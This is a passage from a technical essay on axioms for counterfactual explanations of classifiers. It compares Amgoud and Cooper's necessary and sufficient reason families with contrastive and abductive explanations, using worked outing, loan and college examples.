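Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty together imply Strong Validity, so this combination reduces to Novelty with Strong Validity. Let E be an explanation returned for x. By Equivalence, the explainer returns E for every instance of the same class as x, and by Novelty, none of these instances shares a literal with E. Since E is not empty by Non-Triviality, none of them contains E, as Strong Validity requires.

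All these implications hold for each classifier separately. The classifier with features a and b produces both basic conflicts, so its six instances are enough to prove all seven impossibilities.

The direct proofs are still useful. Deriving the conflict between Feasibility and Weak Validity from the one with Sceptical Validity shows only that some query has no explanation, whereas the direct proof shows that no query has one.

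### The five largest compatible sets

Amgoud and Cooper's Theorem 2 shows that any combination of axioms that Theorem 1 and Proposition 1 do not rule out is compatible. This means that some explainer satisfies every axiom in the combination, and possibly others. Following the series of choices in the proof gives the largest compatible sets.

Giving up Success is enough by itself, since the explainer that returns nothing satisfies everything else.

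Keeping Success but giving up Non-Triviality also means giving up the three validity axioms, since each of them implies Non-Triviality. The explainer that returns only the empty explanation satisfies the five remaining axioms.

If the explainer keeps both Success and Non-Triviality, the conflicts force a choice between Feasibility and Novelty, or neither:

- With Feasibility, every other axiom has to go. Novelty, Equivalence, Coreness, Sceptical Validity and Weak Validity each appear in a conflict with these three, and Strong Validity goes because it implies Weak Validity. To show that Success, Non-Triviality and Feasibility are compatible, Amgoud and Cooper use an explainer that compares x with each instance y of another class and returns x \ y, the old values that differ.
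- With Novelty, the axioms to go are Feasibility, Coreness, Equivalence and Strong Validity. The explainer cSuf, which returns every set of new values that changes the class when written into x, satisfies the other five.
- With neither, Coreness also has to go because it implies Feasibility. The explainer gSuf, which returns every set of literals whose presence in any instance rules out the class of x, satisfies the remaining six.

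| Explainer | Axioms it satisfies |
|---|---|
| returns nothing | all except Success |
| returns only ∅ | Success, Equivalence, Feasibility, Coreness, Novelty |
| gSuf | Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence, Sceptical Validity, Strong Validity, Weak Validity |
| cSuf | Success, Non-Triviality, Sceptical Validity, Novelty, Weak Validity |
| returns x \ y for every y of another class | Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility |

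A combination of axioms is compatible exactly when it is a subset of one of these five sets. Of the 256 combinations that include Success, only 54 are compatible. An explainer that always returns something can satisfy at most six of the nine axioms in general, but it can satisfy more on a single favourable classifier, as in the outing example, where it satisfies seven.

Only the explainer that returns nothing satisfies all eight axioms in the largest set, because any explanation would have to be non-empty and lie both inside and outside x. The set without Non-Triviality also has only one explainer, the one in the table, because Feasibility and Novelty together allow only ∅. Neither set produces an informative explanation, so Amgoud and Cooper's remark that each compatible subset gives rise to a distinct form of counterfactual is too strong.

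The set with three axioms is weak for a different reason. None of Success, Non-Triviality and Feasibility refers to the classifier, so an explainer could satisfy all three by repeating the whole input back to the applicant. The old-values explainer does better because it uses the classifier, which the axioms do not require. For x3, the freezing day with a reader, the old-values explainer returns {freezing}, {reading} and the two together. Only some replacements for the values in each set lead to another class.

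The five largest sets are also not the five families of explainers, despite the matching number. Each family consists of all explainers that satisfy one or two chosen axioms:

- Non-Triviality and Coreness
- Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
- Novelty and Strong Validity
- Strong Validity alone
- Novelty and Weak Validity

The first three pairs are among the combinations that conflict with Success, so every explainer in those families leaves some query unanswered. In the table of largest sets, all three families fall under the first row, together with the explainer that returns nothing. The other two families have gSuf and cSuf as their largest members. The explainer that returns only ∅ belongs to none of the five families, because they all satisfy Non-Triviality. The old-values explainer also belongs to none of them, because it violates Sceptical Validity, which all five satisfy, at least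 vacuously.

### The exception for two-valued features

Of the seven conflicts, the one between Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity disappears if every feature has exactly two values. Each value then has only one possible replacement, so x⊖E has exactly one member for any part E of x. There is always an instance y of another class. If E is x \ y, the only member of x⊖E is y, so E satisfies Sceptical Validity. E is also part of x, so the three axioms are compatible.

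In this setting the old-values explainer also satisfies Sceptical Validity, so its set in the table grows from three axioms to four. If the form at Alice's bank has only yes/no questions and low/high boxes, every refusal has an explanation of the form "had these entries been different" that is certain to be true. Amgoud and Cooper use the fact that x⊖E has one member when they analyse computational complexity, but they state Theorem 1 without the exception. The theorem is still correct, because it covers explainers that must work for features with any number of values.

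The other six conflicts remain. Two of them occur on every query, and the classifier that returns 1 when f1 equals f2 produces the rest:

- Neither class has a core literal, so Non-Triviality conflicts with Coreness, and also with Equivalence and Feasibility.
- The only instance that shares nothing with (0, 0) is (1, 1), which has the same class, so Novelty conflicts with Strong Validity.
- The instances of class 1 contain every literal between them, so Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty conflict.

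Feasibility and Sceptical Validity no longer conflict, so four of the other conflicts no longer follow from theirs. For two-valued features, those four depend on their direct proofs.

The conflict returns if even one feature has three values, as the income form with 15K, 20K and 35K shows. Recoding such a feature as several yes/no features restores compatibility formally, but it allows impossible inputs. For example, if "hot", "mild" and "freezing" each become a yes/no feature, changing only "freezing" to "no" on a freezing day describes a day that is none of the three.

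## Which explainers say what in the input must go?

Two of the five families give explanations that fit the sentence "If it were not the case that E, the decision would have been different", where E is a set of the input's current values. For Alice, E would be {(income, 20K)}. Amgoud and Cooper call such a set a *necessary reason* because the current decision depends on keeping it.

If E contains several values, the sentence doesn't specify whether all of them must change or only one, or whether the rest of the input stays the same. The answers differ between the family that explains whole classes and the one that explains single instances.

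### Reasons for a whole class

A *global necessary reason* for the class of x is a non-empty set E of literals such that every instance missing at least one literal in E has a different class. The explainer gNec returns all of these sets. In the outing table, {hot} is a global necessary reason for the beach, since every day that isn't hot leads to the mountain or the cinema.

Amgoud and Cooper's Theorem 3 states that an explainer satisfies Coreness and Non-Triviality exactly when it never returns anything except global necessary reasons. To prove it, one only has to turn the definition around. If every instance without all of E lies outside the class, then every instance in the class contains all of E, and vice versa. This is the same as saying that every literal in E is core to the class. Therefore

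gNec(Q) = {E : E ≠ ∅ and E ⊆ Core(κ(x))}.

Non-Triviality requires every explanation to meet the first condition, and Coreness requires it to meet the second. So an explainer satisfies both axioms exactly when its outputs are always among those of gNec.

For x1, the hot day with a climber, the only core literal of the class is hot, so gNec returns {{hot}}. For x2 and x3 it returns nothing, because neither the mountain nor the cinema class has a core literal. Amgoud and Cooper instead attribute these two failures to every combination of values appearing in instances of different classes, but that would not rule out a global necessary reason. In the college example, both admitted and rejected candidates have passed the entrance exam, and passing is still a global necessary reason for admission. A global necessary reason requires only that all instances of the class share a literal. Instances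 of other classes may have that literal too, so it need not distinguish the class from the others.

The idea comes from *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, which defines three explainers. The first returns every subset of a class's core literals, the second returns only the minimal non-empty subsets, which are the individual core literals, and the third returns only the full set. Amgoud and Cooper place the last two in the gNec family. This is correct for the second. But if a class has no core literals, the third returns the empty set, so it violates Non-Triviality and is not in the family.

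### Reasons for one instance

A *sceptical necessary reason* is a set E of literals from x such that changing all of them, and nothing else, always changes the class. In symbols, E ⊆ x and κ(y) ≠ κ(x) for every y in x⊖E. The explainer sNec returns all such sets.

By Theorem 5, an explainer satisfies Feasibility and Sceptical Validity exactly when its outputs are always among those of sNec. This follows directly from the definition of sNec, whose first half is the condition that Feasibility places on an explanation and whose second half is the condition of Sceptical Validity. The definition doesn't need to exclude the empty set separately, because Sceptical Validity implies Non-Triviality.

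The table lists the classes that result from changing each non-empty part of x1, x2 and x3. Unchanged classes are in bold.

| What changes | x1 (hot, climbing): beach | x2 (mild, climbing): mountain | x3 (freezing, reading): cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | mountain, cinema | beach, cinema | beach, **cinema** |
| Activity only | **beach**, **beach** | cinema, cinema | mountain, **cinema** |
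| Both | mountain, cinema, cinema, cinema | beach, beach, cinema, **mountain** | beach, beach, mountain, **cinema** |

A part is a sceptical necessary reason when its cell has no bold entry. This gives:

- sNec for x1: {hot} and {hot, climbing}
- sNec for x2: {mild} and {climbing}
- sNec for x3: nothing

The same check on the other six instances shows that every outing except x3 and x8 has a sceptical necessary reason, whereas only the three hot days have a global one. Among the four cinema days, the only sceptical necessary reason for x5 is {freezing}, the only one for x9 is {mild}, and x3 and x8 have none, so sNec violates Equivalence.

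Every global necessary reason (gNec) is also a sceptical one (sNec), because Coreness and Non-Triviality together imply Feasibility and Sceptical Validity. The converse fails for x2, which has two sceptical reasons and no global one.

Sceptical reasons also depend on how finely the model divides a feature's values. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* splits continuous features at every threshold the model uses, so a petal width with thresholds at 0.6, 1.5 and 1.7 gets four values. Each extra value is another replacement that has to change the class. Suppose Alice's bank would refuse her at any income below 30K and accept her above it. If 30K is the only threshold, her income is a sceptical necessary reason for the refusal. If the model also has a threshold at 18K that matters only for other applicants, the bank's decision for Alice is the same as before at every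 income, but her income is no longer a reason, because she would still be refused if it changed to the lowest band.

### Two readings of "not E"

In the definition of a global reason, "not E" means that at least one literal of E is missing, and the rest of the instance can be anything. In the definition of a sceptical reason, "not E" means that every literal of E has changed and the rest of the instance has stayed the same.

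For x1, the set {hot, climbing} is not a global reason, because a hot day with a reader lacks one of the two literals and is still a beach day. It is a sceptical reason, because the decision is never the beach if both literals change.

The everyday sentence may have yet another meaning. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, adapt the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals to classifiers with yes/no inputs. On this account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when, among the instances where A is true, B is true in all those closest to the actual one. Liu and Lorini measure closeness by the number of features that keep their values, so the closest instances where E is false change exactly one literal of E.

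Applied to the outing table, this reading gives the opposite verdict to the sceptical one in both of these cases:

- "If it had not been a hot day with a climber, the decision would not have been the beach" is false for x1, because changing only the activity leaves the decision at the beach. But {hot, climbing} is a sceptical reason.
- "If it had not been a mild day with a climber, the decision would not have been the mountain" is true for x2, because any single change leads to the beach or the cinema. But {mild, climbing} is not a sceptical reason, because changing both can lead to the freezing day with a skier.

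A system that presents the output of sNec to users should therefore say "if the temperature and the activity had both been different". Likewise, when Liu and Lorini connect their explanations to Lewis's conditionals, they reverse every literal in the explanation to form the antecedent, instead of saying only that at least one literal is false.

### Which parts of a reason are also reasons

Any non-empty subset of a global necessary reason is also a global necessary reason, since it still consists of core literals. So is the union of two global necessary reasons for the same class. The core literals therefore determine every explanation gNec can produce for the class.

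Sceptical reasons have neither property, as {hot, climbing} for x1 and {mild, climbing} for x2 have shown.

A more extreme case is a classifier with several yes/no features whose decision depends only on whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Changing a set of features changes the decision exactly when the set has an odd number of members. With three features, each single value is a sceptical reason, and so is the set of all three, but no pair is. An explainer that returned only the minimal reasons would still belong to the sNec family, but a reader could not work out from its output which larger sets are also reasons.

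### Contrastive explanations

Researchers who compute explanations by logical reasoning about the model usually use a weaker notion. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines a *contrastive explanation* as a minimal part of the instance such that *some* new values for those features change the class. In the table above, a part only needs one entry that isn't bold, and no smaller part may have one. Although x3 has no sceptical reason, it has two contrastive explanations: {freezing}, because a hot day would lead to the beach, and {reading}, because a skier would go to the mountain.

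Every query has a contrastive explanation because some instance y has a different class from x, and changing the literals of x that are not in y can turn x into y. This set of literals, or a subset of it, is minimal.

If every feature has two values, each literal has only one replacement, so "some change" and "every change" mean the same thing. Contrastive explanations are then exactly the minimal sceptical reasons. This is the case in Liu and Lorini's main example. The loan applicant, also called Alice, is an employed woman who rents her home, and the bank accepts only employed applicants who are men or own property. Her two contrastive explanations are that she is not a man and that she doesn't own property.

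Another example with yes/no features comes from *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, which uses the name "necessary reasons" for contrastive explanations. Luna, who had applied before, has won a college place. Her hometown is rich, her grades are good, she has worked, and she passed the exam. The paper derives a formula, the *complete reason*, that states which of her own characteristics support the decision. It has four conditions:

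- She comes from a rich hometown.
- She passed the exam or has good grades.
- She passed the exam or has work experience.
- She is not a first-time applicant, or has good grades, or has work experience.

Luna would lose her place if one of these conditions failed and everything else stayed the same, so each condition gives one contrastive explanation. The first is that she could have lost the place because of her hometown alone, and the second is that she would have lost it if she had neither passed the exam nor earned good grades. None of these explanations is a global reason, because the admitted applicants share no characteristic under this rule.

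Contrastive explanations also determine the *abductive* explanations, the minimal parts of x that guarantee its class. A part A of x guarantees the class exactly when every instance of another class lacks at least one literal in A. The abductive explanations are therefore the minimal sets that share a literal with every contrastive explanation. For x3, such a set needs both freezing and reading, so only the whole instance guarantees the cinema. In 2020 Ignatiev and colleagues proved this relationship in both directions and used it to list all explanations of both kinds.

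Sceptical reasons cannot replace contrastive explanations here. The only sceptical reason for x5, the freezing day with a climber, is {freezing}. But a freezing day does not guarantee a trip to the cinema, because a skier would go to the mountain.

### A sixth type without a theorem

The closely related old-values explainer returns x \ y for every instance y of another class. Its minimal outputs are the contrastive explanations. For x3 it also returns {freezing, reading}, which is not minimal.

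One could call the outputs of the old-values explainer *credulous necessary reasons*, since they require only that some member of x⊖E has a different class, whereas sceptical reasons require that every member does. Amgoud and Cooper divide the reasons that name new values into global, sceptical and credulous ones, but they have no credulous category for reasons that name old values. The old-values explainer appears only in one of their proofs.

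No combination of their nine axioms can characterise this sixth type. The old-values explainer satisfies only Success, Non-Triviality and Feasibility. An explainer that returns every non-empty part of x satisfies exactly the same three, so any combination of axioms that admits the old-values explainer also admits this one. But this explainer is not of the sixth type, because it returns {climbing} for x1 even though changing the activity alone would not alter that decision.

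One extra axiom would be enough. It could be called Credulous Validity:

for every query Q and every E in L(Q), there is some y in x⊖E with κ(y) ≠ κ(x).

An explainer satisfies this axiom exactly when each of its outputs is also an output of the old-values explainer. If y is in x⊖E, then E is x \ y by definition, so if y also has a different class, the old-values explainer returns E. Conversely, whenever that explainer returns x \ y, the instance y shows that the condition holds.

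Credulous Validity implies Feasibility, since x⊖E is empty unless E is part of x, and Non-Triviality, since x⊖∅ contains only x. It requires an instance to exist, so no explanation can satisfy it vacuously, whereas many satisfy Sceptical Validity that way. It is compatible with Success. The new family would contain the whole sNec family, because every part of x has at least one replacement, so if all replacements change the class, at least one does.

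### Is it useful to know that some change would work?

Amgoud and Cooper think that contrastive explanations have little value for the people affected, because in general they "merely guarantee that some change exists, without specifying which one", and are then "of no use to a human user". The objection is a good one for someone who wants advice. On the income form where only 35K leads to approval, {(income, 20K)} is a contrastive explanation of Alice's refusal, but she can't tell from it whether to aim for 35K or 15K.

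They correctly make an exception if all features have two values, but wrongly make another if core literals exist. Suppose a shop refunds new and used items if the customer has a receipt, but never refunds damaged ones. The receipt is core to getting a refund. For a customer with a receipt and a new item, {(condition, new)} is a contrastive explanation, because a damaged item would have got no refund. It is not a sceptical reason, because a used item would have got one.

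An explanation can still be useful when only some changes to the features it names would alter the decision, because some questions are only about whether such a change exists. Liu and Lorini call a decision biased if changing protected features alone, such as gender, could alter it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when it has a contrastive explanation made up only of protected features. An auditor can therefore show that ethnicity can affect a decision by finding one other ethnicity that leads to a different result, even if others do not.

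Ignatiev and colleagues also found a use for them with many-valued features in a 2020 experiment. They trained a model to distinguish real images of handwritten digits from generated ones, with sixteen possible shades for each pixel. Many of the pixels that could change the prediction by themselves were at the edges of the image. The image generator tended to leave a few grey pixels there, which real images rarely have, and the model had learned to rely on this flaw. The researchers didn't need to know which shade would have changed the prediction to discover this.

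The other argument for contrastive explanations is that they are a useful starting point for building other explanations. They always exist, are often short and can be found quickly. Their average length in the 2020 experiments on six tabular datasets was between 1.4 and 3.6 features, and in 2026 Ignatiev and colleagues needed a median of 0.18 seconds for each prediction of their tree ensembles. Ignatiev and colleagues use contrastive explanations as the first step towards conjunctive counterfactual explanations, which add the values to adopt and the values to keep. The search for a contrastive explanation already produces an instance with a different class, which supplies the replacement values that Amgoud and Cooper find missing.

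Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, offer a different solution. They keep the "if it were not" form but list several values for a feature. Their example is Susan, an overweight patient with blood type A whom a classifier judges susceptible to a disease. Only some of the six ways to change both her weight and her blood type reverse the judgement. Their *general necessary reason* is that Susan is overweight or has blood type A, B or AB. This is false only if she has blood type O and a normal or low weight, and both of these combinations reverse the judgement.

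For x3, the corresponding sentence is "if the temperature had been neither freezing nor mild", which leaves only hot and so guarantees a different decision. Such a reason exists for every query, because we can pick any instance y of another class and, for each feature on which x and y differ, list every value except the one in y. Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity therefore conflict only if an explanation is limited to one value per feature. Ji and Darwiche point out that the Feasibility axiom in the 2022 paper by Amgoud and Ben-Naim imposes this limit, and Amgoud and Cooper's version does too.

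However, the more values an explanation excludes, the closer it comes to naming a new one. For Alice, the general necessary reason is that her income is 15K or 20K. The only other option on the form is 35K, so "if your income had been neither 15K nor 20K" means the same as "if your income had been 35K".

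## Which explainers say which new values would change the decision?

The remaining three families give explanations that fit the sentence "If it were the case that E, the decision would have been different", where E lists values to adopt. Amgoud and Cooper call E a *sufficient reason* against the current decision. For Alice, E could be {(income, 35K)}.

This sentence also leaves open whether the rest of the input stays the same. Suppose the bank's form asks for income (15K, 20K or 35K) and whether the applicant has another loan, and the bank approves only applicants who earn 35K and have no other loan. Alice earns 20K and has no other loan. "If your income had been 35K, you would have got the loan" is true if the rest of her form stays the same, but false as a claim about everyone who earns 35K, since the bank refuses those with another loan. The three families differ in which of these claims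 an explanation must support, and in whether E may include values that the applicant already has.

### Values that rule out a class

A *global sufficient reason* against the class of x is a set E of literals such that every instance containing E has a different class from x. The explainer gSuf returns all of these sets. In the outing table, {reading} is a global sufficient reason against the mountain. People who read go to the beach on hot days and to the cinema on all others, so {reading} rules out the mountain but does not determine whether the class is beach or cinema.

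An explainer satisfies Strong Validity exactly when its outputs are always among those of gSuf (Theorem 6). Strong Validity requires that no instance containing E has the class of x, so every such instance must have another class, which is the definition of a global sufficient reason. The definition already rules out the empty set without a separate condition, because x itself contains it.

Every complete instance of another class satisfies Strong Validity, so gSuf always returns something, but much of its output is redundant. Six of its eight reasons for x1 are complete instances, and each of these contains {mild} or {freezing}, which are the other two. Since adding literals to a global sufficient reason always gives another one, the minimal reasons determine all the rest:

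- against the beach: {mild} and {freezing}
- against the mountain: {hot}, {reading}, {freezing, climbing} and {mild, skiing}
- against the cinema: {hot}, {mild, climbing} and {freezing, skiing}

### Leaving out the values that x already has

A *sceptical sufficient reason* is a global sufficient reason that shares no literal with x, and the explainer sSuf returns all of them. By Theorem 7, an explainer satisfies Novelty and Strong Validity exactly when it returns only sceptical sufficient reasons. This follows from Theorem 6, which deals with Strong Validity, because Novelty requires that an explanation E share no literal with x.

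Amgoud and Cooper class these reasons as local, but the guarantee covers every instance that contains E, and only the choice of which values to leave out depends on x. "Sceptical" therefore has a different effect here than it does for necessary reasons, where it means holding the rest of the input fixed. Every global necessary reason is sceptical. The implication is reversed for sufficient reasons, so every sceptical sufficient reason is global.

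### Holding the rest of the input fixed

A *credulous sufficient reason* is the set y \ x of values that an instance y has and x lacks, where y has a different class from x. The explainer cSuf returns all such sets for x. An explainer satisfies Novelty and Weak Validity exactly when, for every x, it returns only sets that cSuf also returns (Theorem 8).

To prove this, first let E be y \ x for some y of another class. E contains no literal of x, so it satisfies Novelty. Writing E into x replaces exactly the values on which x and y differ, so x↓E is y, and E satisfies Weak Validity. Conversely, suppose that E shares no literal with x and that y = x↓E has a different class from x. Then the literals in y but not in x are exactly those in E, so E is y \ x.

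Each instance of another class therefore yields one credulous reason. The table lists the reasons of all three types for x1, x2 and x3.

| | x1 (hot, climbing): beach | x2 (mild, climbing): mountain | x3 (freezing, reading): cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| gSuf | {mild}, {freezing}, x2, x3, x4, x5, x8, x9 | {hot}, {reading}, x1, x3, x5, x6, x7, x8, x9 | {hot}, x1, x2, x4, x6, x7 |
| sSuf | {mild}, {freezing}, x3, x4, x8, x9 | {hot}, {reading}, x3, x6, x7 | {hot}, x1, x2, x7 |
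| cSuf | {mild}, {freezing}, x3, x4, x8, x9 | {hot}, {reading}, {freezing}, {skiing}, x3, x6, x7 | {hot}, {skiing}, x1, x2, x7 |

Adding Novelty to Strong Validity removes x4 and x6 from the reasons for x3. Losing x6, the hot day with a reader, doesn't matter, because {hot} remains and is a stronger claim. Losing x4, the freezing day with a skier, does matter, because the only sceptical reason that still leads to the mountain is x2, which changes both the temperature and the activity when changing the activity would have been enough.

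Weakening Strong Validity to Weak Validity restores that option by allowing {skiing} as an explanation. However, {skiing} would not change the decision if the day also turned mild. For x2, the weaker axiom allows {freezing} and {skiing} as separate explanations. Each alone changes the decision from the mountain to the cinema, but someone who followed both would get x4, where the decision is the mountain again. This can't happen with sceptical reasons, because if two of them can occur in the same instance, their union is also a sceptical reason.

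For x1, sSuf and cSuf return the same sets because every credulous reason against the beach replaces heat with another value. No day without heat is a beach day, so that change rules out the beach whatever the activity.

### Credulous reasons as shortened global ones

Proposition 3 states how the types are related. Every sceptical sufficient reason is both global and credulous, which follows from the axioms because Strong Validity implies Weak Validity. The more informative part is that the credulous reasons are exactly what remains of the global ones after one removes the values that x already has. In symbols,

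cSuf(Q) = {E \ x : E ∈ gSuf(Q)}.

Let E be a global sufficient reason. Writing E \ x into x gives an instance that contains all of E, because the literals of E that are not in E \ x were already in x. This instance therefore has another class, and since E \ x shares no literal with x, it is a credulous reason. Conversely, let E be a credulous reason. The instance x↓E has another class, so it is a global sufficient reason, and removing the literals of x from it leaves E.

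In Alice's case, {(income, 35K), (other loan, no)} is a global sufficient reason against refusal. She already has no other loan, so the credulous reason is {(income, 35K)}. This omits the loan condition, so Alice can't tell from it that if she takes out another loan before she reapplies, an income of 35K would no longer be enough to rule out refusal.

The proposition also explains every reason that Weak Validity allows. Removing the old value from x6 leaves {hot}, which still rules out the cinema by itself, but removing the old value from x4 leaves {skiing}, which doesn't rule out the cinema without the freezing temperature. The reasons in cSuf but not in sSuf are exactly those like x4, whose guarantee depends on a value x already had.

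Adding every unchanged value to a credulous reason always turns it back into a global one, but far fewer may be enough. The 2026 method of Ignatiev and colleagues searches for a small sufficient set.

### When no sceptical sufficient reason exists

A sceptical sufficient reason for x exists exactly when some instance of another class shares no literal with x. This follows from the argument given for the conflict between Novelty and Strong Validity. All nine outings have such a reason, but Alice's application does not, because it shares the literal "no other loan" with the only application that the bank approves.

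For an applicant who also earns 20K but has another loan, {(income, 35K), (other loan, no)} is a sceptical sufficient reason. So sSuf returns a reason for this applicant, who would have to change two things, but nothing for Alice, who would have to change only one. When there are two classes, sSuf returns nothing whenever x already has a core literal of the other class. In the college example, every admitted candidate has passed the entrance exam, so no rejected candidate who passed has a sceptical sufficient reason.

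If every feature has two values, only the instance with every value flipped shares no literal with x. A sceptical sufficient reason then exists exactly when this flipped instance has a different class from x.

An example in Amgoud and Cooper's appendix has two such features and three classes. The instance (0, 0) is in class c1, (0, 1) and (1, 0) are in c2, and (1, 1) is in c3. Flipping both values of (0, 1) gives (1, 0), which is in the same class, so (0, 1) has no sceptical sufficient reason. Flipping both values of (0, 0) gives (1, 1), which is in another class, though changing either value to 1 is enough to rule out c1.

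A sceptical sufficient reason may be long even when one exists. Suppose a classifier depends only on whether the number of yeses is odd or even. With three features, every instance has exactly one such reason, and it consists of all three flipped values, because leaving any feature open would allow either class. With four features, no instance has one, because flipping every value never changes the class. Yet in both cases, changing any one answer and keeping the others would change the decision.

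### Do the theorems say more than the definitions?

One can object that these theorems are almost trivial. The proof of Theorem 6 replaces "there is no instance that" with "every instance does not", and Theorem 7 adds the same condition to both sides. Theorem 8 needs an argument of a few lines, because its definition starts from another instance y whereas the axioms start from E.

Belonging to a family also doesn't show that an explainer is good, because the explainer that returns nothing belongs to all five. Amgoud and Cooper overlook this in one row of their comparison table, where they list every explainer in the sSuf and cSuf families as violating Coreness. The explainer that returns nothing satisfies Coreness, as they note in their appendix. Their Theorem 9 excludes this explainer from the cSuf family by adding Success.

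The count of five types of counterfactual reflects a judgement about which combinations of axioms are worth naming, and the theorems do not establish it. Seven of the axioms test explanations one at a time, and any selection of these seven defines a family. After accounting for implications between the axioms, the 128 possible selections give sixteen different families. Most of the eleven without a theorem are uninteresting, because they either admit the empty explanation or do not depend on the classifier. But the family defined by Weak Validity alone is a serious candidate for a sixth type. It allows an explanation to mention old values alongside new ones, provided that writing them all into x changes the class. For x3, its largest explainer returns seven sets: the five credulous reasons together with x4 and x6.

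A representation theorem can also derive something that none of its axioms states. The 2024 paper by Amgoud and colleagues has an example for explainers that work from a sample of inputs. Its Validity axiom requires a guarantee only within the sample, and its Monotonicity axiom requires every explanation to remain an explanation when the sample grows. Since the sample could grow to include every input, the two axioms together require the guarantee to hold for all inputs. The other two axioms are Feasibility and Strong Completeness, which requires the explainer to return every part of x that guarantees the class for all inputs. Exactly one explainer satisfies all four axioms.

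The nine axioms for counterfactuals could support a similar theorem. As shown earlier, Weak Validity and Equivalence together imply Strong Validity, so an explainer satisfies Weak Validity and Equivalence exactly when it returns only global sufficient reasons and returns the same ones for all instances of a class. Together, the two axioms guarantee a result for every input that contains E, although Weak Validity checks only one altered input and Equivalence doesn't refer to changes. Amgoud and Cooper's representation theorems for sufficient reasons do not use Equivalence.

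The existing theorems are still useful even though their proofs are short. Theorem 8 covers every explainer that satisfies Novelty and Weak Validity, including those that nobody has built yet. A designer who accepts these two axioms only has to decide which of the sets y \ x to return. The designer can also filter out any reasons, such as those that require a change of age, because an explainer that returns fewer reasons stays in the family. Filtering can leave some queries unanswered, but it can't introduce a false claim.

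One can also use the theorems to classify a method without knowing how it searches. This requires checking whether its outputs contain any of x's old values, whether writing an output into x changes the class, and whether every other instance that contains that output also avoids the class of x. A single output can exclude a method from a family. For example, a method that returns {skiing} for x3 might belong to the cSuf family, but it can't belong to the sSuf or gSuf families, because {skiing} fails Strong Validity.

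### Are global sufficient reasons new?

Amgoud and Cooper present three of their five types as new: sceptical necessary reasons, global sufficient reasons and sceptical sufficient reasons. The claim is doubtful for global sufficient reasons. In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva introduced the *counterexample* to a prediction, a set of feature values that forces the model to make a different prediction. They were mostly interested in minimal sets. In one of their examples, a model predicts whether a customer will wait for a table at a restaurant. An estimated wait of more than 60 minutes is a counterexample to "will wait", because the model then predicts "won't wait" whatever the other features are.

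Whether these counterexamples are exactly the minimal global sufficient reasons depends on how one reads the paper. Its formal definition requires a counterexample to guarantee one particular other class, so {mild} is not a counterexample to the beach, since some mild days lead to the mountain and others to the cinema. But the surrounding text and the proof of the main theorem require a counterexample only to rule out the original class, which {mild} does. With only two classes, the two readings are equivalent.

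The paper's main result supports the broader reading. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that every set of values that guarantees a class conflicts with every counterexample to that class, meaning that they differ on the value of some feature. Otherwise, some instance would contain both sets and would have to belong to both the original class and a different one. They added that the minimal counterexamples are computable from the minimal guaranteeing sets, by finding the smallest combinations that conflict with all of them. For the beach, the only minimal guaranteeing set is {hot}, and the smallest sets that conflict with it are {mild} and {freezing}. These are the minimal global sufficient reasons against the beach, but they are not counterexamples under the narrow definition.

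Their experiment shows how long such a reason can be. They trained neural networks to distinguish handwritten fives from sixes in images with only black and white pixels. For one image of a five, they let 20 pixels vary and kept the rest fixed. If any of the 20 was black, the network classified the image as a five. It classified the image as a six when all 20 were white, so this was the only counterexample.

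The 2019 paper also contains the main step of Proposition 3. Ignatiev and colleagues define an *adversarial example* as the closest input with a different prediction. To obtain one, they take the counterexample closest to the original input and fill in its missing features from that input. This is the overwriting operation x↓E applied to a global sufficient reason. The idea remained in use in the same line of research, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) has a section on counterexamples and global explanations.

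Amgoud and Ben-Naim's 2022 paper is a further precedent when there are only two classes. Ruling out a refusal is then the same as guaranteeing an approval, so the global sufficient reasons against refusal are the guaranteeing sets for approval that the earlier paper characterised by axioms. Amgoud and Cooper add a version that covers any number of classes and does not require minimality, and they characterise it by Strong Validity. There is a stronger case that sceptical sufficient reasons are new, because the 2019 counterexamples do not depend on a particular input and so may contain values that the input already has.

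## Which explainers always return an answer, and where do existing methods fall?

Only two of the five families, those of global and credulous sufficient reasons (gSuf and cSuf), contain explainers that answer every query. Both also include the explainer that returns nothing.

Theorem 9 of Amgoud and Cooper describes the explainers in the cSuf family that always return an answer. These are the explainers that satisfy Success, Novelty and Weak Validity, and each behaves as if it ranked all partial assignments and returned the highest-ranked ones.

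### The top of a faithful ranking

A ranking here is a preorder, a reflexive and transitive relation "at least as good as". It can contain ties and leave pairs of assignments uncompared. An assignment is at the top if no other is strictly better. A *faithful ranking* gives each query a preorder that puts every credulous sufficient reason strictly above every partial assignment that is not one.

For x3, the freezing day with a reader, the credulous reasons are {hot}, {skiing}, x1, x2 and x7. A faithful ranking must place these five above the other eleven partial assignments, but each group can be in any order.

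To prove one direction of the theorem, suppose an explainer always returns the top of a faithful ranking. There are finitely many partial assignments, so at least one is at the top, and the explainer satisfies Success. At least one credulous reason exists, and it ranks above everything that is not a credulous reason. The top therefore contains only credulous reasons, which satisfy Novelty and Weak Validity.

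For the other direction, Amgoud and Cooper assert that a suitable ranking exists but do not build it. Three tiers are enough:

1. the explanations that the explainer returns for this query
2. all other credulous reasons
3. everything else

Assignments in the same tier tie, and a higher tier ranks above a lower one. By Novelty and Weak Validity, the explainer returns only credulous reasons, so the top two tiers together contain exactly those reasons and the ranking is faithful. By Success, the first tier is not empty, so it is the top of the ranking.

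This construction works for any non-empty choice of credulous reasons. For example, an explainer could return only x7 for x3, meaning "had it been a hot day with a skier", even though heat alone would have changed the decision. Each of the nine outings has five, six or seven credulous reasons, depending on its class, and an explainer may return any non-empty set of them for each outing. This gives about 3.7 quadrillion ways to explain this small classifier, all of which satisfy the three axioms.

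The proof also uses only one property of credulous reasons, which is that each query has at least one permitted explanation. The same argument therefore shows that an explainer satisfies Success and Strong Validity exactly when it returns the top of a ranking that puts global sufficient reasons strictly above everything else.

### Nothing ties one query to another

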